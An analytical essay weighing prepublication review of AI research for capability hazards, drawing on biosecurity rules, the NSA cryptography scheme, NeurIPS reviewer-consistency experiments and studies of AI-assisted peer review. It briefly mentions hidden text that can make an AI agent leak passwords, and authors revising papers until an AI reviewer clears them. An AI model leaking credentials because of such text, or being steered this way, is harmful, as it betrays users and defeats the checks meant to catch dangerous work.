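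Rules on handling select agents suggest how much compliance can slow research. Discover's *Study* reports that after new American security laws, anthrax papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to three and Ebola papers from 14 to six, while the figure for a comparison microbe stayed the same. Researchers complained about paperwork. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes an Army scientist who had waited nine months for a sample and who said that newcomers needed six to nine months to get into a secure laboratory, compared with about a month for her in 1998.

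The fall in papers per dollar probably overstates the effect of the rules. The total number of papers rose, so funding must have grown even faster, and new funding often takes years to produce results. These laws also govern microbes rather than manuscripts, which makes them closer to Scher's idea of registering controlled AI research than to a check on finished papers.

### When one missed paper outweighs many wrong holds

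Supporters of strict review can accept all these harms and still argue that letting through a paper that should have been held is worse, because reviewers can release a wrongly held paper later but nobody can take back a published one. The NSA worried about a single "blockbuster" for the same reason.

In the example, reviewers wrongly hold 490 of the 10,000 papers and rightly hold 180. The holds therefore do more good than harm if publishing a harmful paper does, on average, more than 2.7 times as much net harm as wrongly holding a harmless one. For safety papers, with 147 wrong holds and 18 right ones, this threshold is about 8.2. Counting the two-month delay for cleared papers raises the safety threshold to nearly 18.

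An average safety paper is a small part of the field's work, so a ratio of 18 is not as high as it may sound. If the 1,000 papers are everything the field produces in a year, each one represents about 0.37 days of the whole field's effort. The wrong holds and the delay together would then lose about 116 days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer was worth around two years of AI progress. If faster progress takes the same amount of time from safety researchers, preventing one such advance would save about six times as much time as the field loses in the year.

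Whether the holds are worthwhile therefore depends on how often such a paper appears. The reviewers catch 90 percent of harmful papers. If an advance the size of the transformer were the only harm at stake, the holds would be worthwhile if the chance of one appearing among a year's safety papers were above 18 percent. That assumes a hold prevents the advance altogether. If another group would publish the same idea six months later, the hold only delays the advance by six months, and the chance would have to be above 70 percent.

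Both thresholds look high for safety research. The transformer came from researchers trying to build a better model. The nearest equivalent from safety research is training on human feedback, and people still dispute whether holding back the early papers would have slowed it much. The thresholds would be even higher if the papers wrongly held back were better than average. That is likely if the work that explains the most about AI systems also looks the most dangerous. If those papers were worth five times the average, the 18 percent would become 50.

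The argument is much stronger for capability research, where large advances are more common and wrongly holding a paper does little harm to safety work. It also supports holding the rare safety paper that might bring a very large advance. But it is a poor reason to hold a paper that could plausibly do no worse than save developers a few percent, because wrongly holding or wrongly releasing that paper would do little harm.

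### Ways to make a wrong hold cheaper

Some measures could reduce the losses without making reviewers more accurate, such as a deadline after which a paper is cleared if reviewers haven't responded. Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) had a 60-day limit of this kind. Under the wording that Wallerstein reproduces, Adleman had to delay publication only if officials finished their review "within sixty days of receipt by NSF of such material".

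A case from 2005 shows what can happen when a review has no deadline and silence has no agreed meaning. The author of a paper on how terrorists might poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin consulted the US health department before publication. By Campbell's account, the department said it had advised against publishing, while the author denied getting a response. The journal had already approved the paper when officials intervened, and it delayed publication while they talked.

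A review deadline can let harmful papers out unread. If the reviewers in the example reach only 8,000 of the 10,000 papers in time, the other 2,000 are released without review, including about 40 harmful ones, and the number of harmful papers missed rises from 20 to 56. Reviewers who fear this may hold whatever they haven't finished, which would defeat the purpose of the deadline. A deadline also doesn't limit delays outside the review. When Ronald Rivest's turn came, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the wording of Adleman's award, and Rivest's grant arrived more than nine months after Adleman's. The negotiation may have delayed him longer than a 60-day review would have.

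Reviewers could instead remove the method section and allow the rest of the paper to be published, as the biosecurity board first recommended for the flu papers. This keeps the main finding public, but readers can't verify it or build on it. The ASM decided not to restrict the methods sections in its journals, and *Nature*'s editors concluded after the flu dispute that they would not consider redacting key details in future. Removing the method would make an evaluation paper easy for the developer to dismiss and would leave almost nothing of an alignment paper.

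Redaction makes more sense when the danger may be temporary. *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* discusses a journal that let authors leave out normally essential information about a newly discovered toxin because no countermeasure existed. Once one exists, the authors can restore the details at much lower risk. A cheaper way to train AI models has no such countermeasure, so a reviewer would have trouble saying when to restore the missing section.

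Closed sharing can still give the method to the people who most need it. The board wanted this for the flu papers, but the government could not set it up in time. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that one laboratory was in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the details. Gottron and Shea add that countries had agreed to share flu samples in return for the benefits of the research, and some might have stopped sharing them if other countries had withheld the results. Campbell had raised further practical questions in 2005, including who would pay to maintain a restricted archive.

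AI safety researchers could probably draw up a list more easily, because fewer people are involved and many already know one another. But anyone not on the list would be unable to read the paper, including students, people in other fields and critics whom the organisers distrust. A longer list excludes fewer people but makes a leak more likely, as Conjecture calculated for its own secrets.

Researchers could also announce a result and keep the method secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings. This works best for warnings. If companies learn that hidden text can make an AI agent leak passwords, they can stop giving it passwords without knowing how the attack works. But they have to trust whoever announces the result, and a laboratory could use unverifiable warnings to damage a competitor.

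Announcing a capability advance can be an information hazard even if the method is withheld. Before the ferret experiments, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could spread easily between people, and even from a paper stripped of its methods they would have learned that it could spread through the air between mammals. If a safety team announced that it had accidentally found a way to halve the cost of training, other developers would know that such a method existed and that looking for it was worth the money.

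## Who could do the reviewing

How often a review body makes mistakes depends partly on who its reviewers are. In his 1982 account of the NSA's voluntary scheme, Wallerstein described three features of cryptography that anyone copying the scheme in another field would have to consider. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of them working colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency was expert in the subject and used it in its own work. Few papers caused problems. Wallerstein thought that without these advantages, the government would find it far harder to judge how a single paper might affect national security.

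### AI compared with cryptography

AI research is now hundreds of times larger than cryptography was then. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, received 24,661 papers from 76,159 authors in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts submissions to NeurIPS, another main conference, at 30,709, while *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel) puts them at around 40,000. A third conference, AAAI, fully reviewed 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. Using the lower NeurIPS figure, the three conferences handled about 78,000 papers. That total counts some papers more than once, because they were rejected and resubmitted, but it leaves out other conferences and work that appears only online.

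MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so an AI review body could not rely on personal acquaintance as cryptography reviewers could. When cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, reviewers could know nearly all of them, and one university's habits made a difference. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, routinely sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

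Reading the papers might still take fewer people than these numbers suggest. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours. With three reviews per paper, NeurIPS alone used about 184,000 hours in 2026, equal to 92 people working full time for a year. But a body looking only for capability advances could clear most papers quickly. Suppose one person spends 15 minutes on each of the 78,000 papers and refers 3 percent of them, about the rate at the microbiology journals, to three reviewers who spend two hours each. The total is about 34,000 hours a year, or 17 people working full time. A government could easily pay that many people, but it would have more trouble finding 17 who can recognise an important advance in 15 minutes.

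A reviewer needs to know about unpublished work to estimate *p*, the probability that publication leads to an advance that would not have come anyway. The NSA employed people with this knowledge of cryptography, and its director could tell Congress in 1980 that no idea from universities or companies had so far been new to the government. In AI, the companies that train the most advanced models have the most knowledge of this kind, but each knows only its own unpublished methods.

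Problem papers may also be much more common in AI. The NSA objected to only two papers out of 46. If 2 percent of the 78,000 AI papers were harmful, as in the earlier made-up example, reviewers would have to handle almost 1,600. The true number depends heavily on the threshold, because many AI researchers are openly trying to make systems more capable or cheaper. Under a rule like MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts improvements of any size, much of the field's ordinary output could count as a problem.

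### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently its reviewers choose papers. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly selected about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had two independent committees judge them, with at least three reviewers per paper on each committee. In 2021 the chairs repeated the experiment with more papers, and didn't tell the reviewers that a second committee existed. The table combines results from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The last column covers papers that reviewers flagged for a separate ethics review, and is based on the assumption that the flags came from the same 882 papers.

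| | Acceptances, 2014 | Acceptances, 2021 | Ethics flags, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 | 882 |
| Chosen by both committees | 22 | 99 | 3 |
| Chosen by only one | 43 | 203 | 39 |
| Chosen by neither | 101 | 580 | 840 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Improvement over random choice | 31% | 35% | 11% |

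In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees did only slightly better than chance. There is no sign that reviewers became less consistent as the conference grew more than fivefold, although the 2014 experiment was small. *The Review Lottery* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 33 percent for the disagreement in 2014, which includes the whole interval for 2021.

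NeurIPS does not seem to have run the experiment a third time. In November 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues still based their model of peer review on the first two. More recent work compares reviews from a single committee. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

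Part of the disagreement is a matter of taste. After correcting for how harshly each reviewer marks, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. Reviewers also notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break the 2021 reviews into separate criticisms, and found that only about a third of one committee's criticisms also came up in the other's reviews. They estimate that a single reviewer raises about 6 percent of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually raise. If all issues were equally easy to notice, three reviewers would together raise about 18 percent.

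The prompt-learning paper suggests a cheaper architecture in one paragraph near the end, so a reviewer looking specifically for capability advances would be more likely to notice it than one writing a general review. A checklist might help too. When Liu and colleagues gave 20 people a checklist learned from past reviews, the error in their ranking of papers, measured against the order from NeurIPS 2021, fell by about half. They warn that a shared checklist can also introduce a shared bias. If the checklist covered training costs but not new ways to test architectures, every reviewer might miss the feature of the induction-heads paper that helped Fu and colleagues.

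### From quality to danger

These experiments show only indirectly how well reviewers would agree on which papers are dangerous. A NeurIPS committee accepts roughly a quarter of papers, and many of its disagreements concern borderline cases. Reviewers looking for dangerous papers would pick out far fewer, which could make agreement easier if the dangerous papers stood out. At NeurIPS, however, committees agreed less about which papers were best than about which to accept. The 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists.

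Danger also depends on what readers later do with a paper, so reviewers could agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting their references would be consistent without being correct. They also found that, seven years after the 2014 conference, the correlation between an accepted paper's review score and its citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nobody had asked the reviewers to predict citations, and a paper can be influential without advancing capabilities. But a reviewer judging danger has to predict some kind of influence, and experts' opinions of quality apparently don't help much with that among accepted papers.

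More encouragingly, rejected papers with lower scores later received fewer citations. Reviewers may therefore be able to clear many papers that will never matter, even if they can't tell which of the rest will.

The ethics flags are the closest of these measurements to a judgment of danger. Of the 23 papers that one committee flagged, the other flagged only three. The committees disagreed about 4.4 percent of all papers, much less than 23 percent, but each flagged so few that random flagging would have produced almost the same figure. The flags are an imperfect comparison because they covered privacy, discrimination and research integrity as well as harmful uses, and reviewers were unsure what to flag. A narrower criterion with worked examples would probably produce better agreement.

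Even with months to judge, experts can agree completely about the danger of one paper and be deeply divided over another on the same topic. The US biosecurity board reviewed two H5N1 bird flu papers, one from Kawaoka's group and one from Fouchier's, both of which had made the virus spread between ferrets. According to Gottron and Shea, the board reversed its first recommendation unanimously for Kawaoka's paper but by only 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Two board members chosen at random would have disagreed about Fouchier's paper 47 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if they had voted by coin toss.

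Outsiders can't examine the classified briefing or tell how much it, the revised manuscripts and the new data each contributed to the reversal. But the board reversed its decision after receiving information that was not in the original manuscripts, which is a good reason for reviewers to question authors and outside specialists before making a first decision. The six members who still objected also had access to the new information. Later events can't easily show which side was right, because a small risk of disaster usually doesn't lead to one.

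### Why the best-informed reviewers are hard to use

The people most likely to recognise a capability advance work at the companies that build frontier models. They know which ideas have failed at scale and which their employers already use. As outside reviewers, they would also read their competitors' manuscripts. One might vote to hold back a rival's paper and then use its idea at work. Even an honest reviewer would remember an idea simple enough to explain in two sentences.

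An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would keep reviewers away from papers by direct competitors. Applied to every company training frontier models, it would exclude most of the people with inside knowledge. A narrower rule that excluded only employees of the company that wrote the paper would miss an interest that the large companies share. Suppose a university group finds a way to train a good model on a small budget. Every large developer would benefit from a hold, because publication would help new competitors enter the market. Reviewers from three different companies could agree to a hold for commercial reasons while appearing to confirm one another's judgment.

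Independent safety researchers have less to gain from suppressing a commercial rival, but they may not know what the companies have kept secret. As a result, a researcher might withhold the prompt-learning paper because of a design that every major developer already uses, or clear a modest technical result without knowing that it solves the one problem delaying a much cheaper model. Because the field is small, safety researchers would also often judge the work of friends, collaborators and people who might later review them.

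A government could try to fill this gap by giving reviewers security clearances and access to companies' unpublished methods, but it would then lose many foreign experts. Reuters, in the report carried by Geo News, says that governments often require clearances for sensitive contract work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A rule like the one the NSA has reportedly drafted could exclude some of the most qualified people at American AI companies. The problem would be worse under the agreement MIRI proposes between the United States and China, since neither country is likely to clear the other's citizens to read its companies' secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that verifying their agreement could leak sensitive information. A review office would add to that risk by collecting the most useful unpublished findings in one place.

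Conferences deal with a shortage of reviewers by asking authors to review one another. This doesn't always work even for ordinary papers. ICLR, another large conference, found that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that every submission supply a reader and that twenty of these readers rank a short summary of each paper. In their simulations, this selects better papers with a little over half the current reviewing hours. It would be a poor design for reviewing danger, because a short summary may contain an entire dangerous idea, and twenty people from other research groups would have read it before anyone decided whether to hold the paper back.

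### Panels, reasons and appeals

A panel can be more accurate than its members. If each member judges correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the majority of a panel of three is right with probability

*q*<sup>3</sup> + 3*q*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *q*)

If each member is right 60 percent of the time, a panel of three is right 65 percent of the time and a panel of five 68 percent. In the earlier example of interpretability papers, sorting them was better than holding them all only if the reviewer was right more than two-thirds of the time. A panel of five would be barely accurate enough, and a panel of three would not be.

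Having several reviewers doesn't improve a panel's decisions if they all make the same mistakes. If five safety researchers don't know that a design is already in use, they will all overestimate what publishing it would change, and voting won't correct the error. A mixed panel is useful mainly because its members have different gaps in their knowledge. It might include an academic who knows the earlier literature, a safety researcher who can judge what auditors would lose from a hold, and a government scientist with access to some company secrets.

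Company employees could inform the panel without voting. For the prompt-learning paper, the panel might ask employees of two developers, separately and in confidence, whether anyone there had tried an architecture based on searching and copying. If both said it had failed, the panel would have good reason to lower its estimate of *p*. The employees could lie or reveal trade secrets to the panel, but asking them separately would at least make it harder for one company to mislead the panel. Like the non-NSA majority on the study group's appeal committee, this arrangement would prevent the people with the most inside knowledge from deciding a case alone.

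Published reasons would help authors predict decisions and let outsiders look for bias, but they can also reveal what the reviewers wanted to hide. If the panel announced that it had held the prompt-learning paper because of a paragraph about architecture, other developers would know where to look. The panel could instead publish the vote and the criterion immediately, and release the full reasons once the finding had appeared elsewhere. When it cleared a paper, it could often explain why much sooner, since the paper would be public anyway. Over time, these explanations would give authors precedents for what is safe to publish.

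Appeals work best if new people hear them. After the 2021 experiment, the NeurIPS chairs showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers the two committees had disagreed on. The members stood by their own committee's decision in 45 percent of responses and said the other committee was right in only 7 percent. Most of the rest called the paper borderline. People who had held a paper would probably be just as reluctant to change their minds on appeal.

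Appeals also release some papers that reviewers were right to hold. In the earlier example with 10,000 papers, reviewers held 490 harmless papers and 180 harmful ones. Suppose all the authors appeal, and a second panel releases a tenth of the harmful papers and half of the harmless ones, which is about how often one NeurIPS committee rejected papers that the other had accepted. The panel would release 245 harmless papers and 18 harmful ones. The appeals would be worthwhile unless releasing a harmful paper did more than about 14 times as much harm as holding a harmless one.

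Appeals would not catch papers that were wrongly cleared, because authors don't appeal against permission to publish. The body would have to send some cleared papers to a second panel before releasing them. NeurIPS did something similar when it reviewed a tenth of its submissions twice, which added about 10 percent to its committee's workload.

### AI systems as first readers

AI systems could do the first reading, which means getting through tens of thousands of papers quickly. The AAAI conference has already tried this for ordinary peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. At that price, reading the 78,000 papers at the three conferences would cost less than $80,000. The system examined each paper in stages, which covered its evaluations, correctness and significance,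 among other things, and then criticised and revised its own draft review. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. Committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. About 47 percent agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Some respondents wrote that the AI had trouble judging which issues were important. A reviewer screening for danger needs that judgment, because most papers contain some small improvement and few contain a large one.

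Several studies have compared AI and human scores, usually on ICLR papers. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average human score than another human reviewer did, at 0.882 against 0.835 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two other models did worse than the human. This measure favors reviewers who give middling scores, because those are seldom far from the average. On a harder test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the accepted paper above the rejected one in about 71 percent of pairs. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.281 between one model's scores and human scores, slightly above the 0.264 between humans, but humans agree so little that matching them is not a high standard.

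AI reviewers also have trouble with the upper end of the scale. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5 gave ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, while human reviewers gave 4.3. An operator could correct for generous marking by raising the threshold, but only if the model ranks papers roughly correctly. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that none of three models reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers chosen for talks and those chosen for posters. If models have similar trouble rating danger, they may be more useful for clearing harmless papers than for finding the most harmful ones.

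The same model can also give a paper different scores. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study that had models review each paper ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score every time for only 56.5 percent of papers. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation but would not stop scores from depending on how the instructions are worded. *PRAIB* (2026) compared each model's scores under two versions of the instructions and found almost no agreement for most of the models it tested, although GPT-5's scores agreed fairly well. A review body would have to settle on its wording and test it before using it to hold papers.

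Authors would have a reason to exploit these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues note that AI reviewers can be gamed. A company that wanted to publish a more efficient design could describe the saving vaguely or move it to an appendix. If the company had access to the reviewing model, it could revise the paper until the model cleared it. Random human checks of cleared papers would make such gaming riskier.

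Secrecy is a problem even when the reviewers are supposed to be human. In 2026, ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. If that rate held for all reviewers under the ban and they acted independently, the chance that at least one of three such reviewers on a paper had used a language model would be 53 percent. Some may have pasted in only their own text. But someone reviewing a held manuscript for danger who pasted it into a commercial chatbot could be sending it to a company that would benefit from the finding. A review body could avoid this by running a model on its own computers and letting reviewers open the manuscript only there.

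None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, tested whether a model can judge if publishing a paper would advance AI capabilities. The closest work is probably by Sharma and colleagues, who had a language model score biology preprints for biosecurity risk but did not have people check the scores on a large scale. Bao and colleagues tested a related skill by asking models to judge research ideas that scientists had also rated. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, though these were older models, and one that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did considerably better. Training a model to recognise capability advances in the same way would require a large set of reliable expert judgments, which nobody has yet collected.

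Hindsight would also distort a test of an AI reviewer, because a current model was trained on text about ChatGPT and would probably flag the 2017 paper on human preferences for the wrong reason. A fair test would use papers that appeared after the model's training ended. If human reviewers recorded forecasts about the same papers, we could check whether the model's forecasts were at least as good as those of the people it was meant to help.
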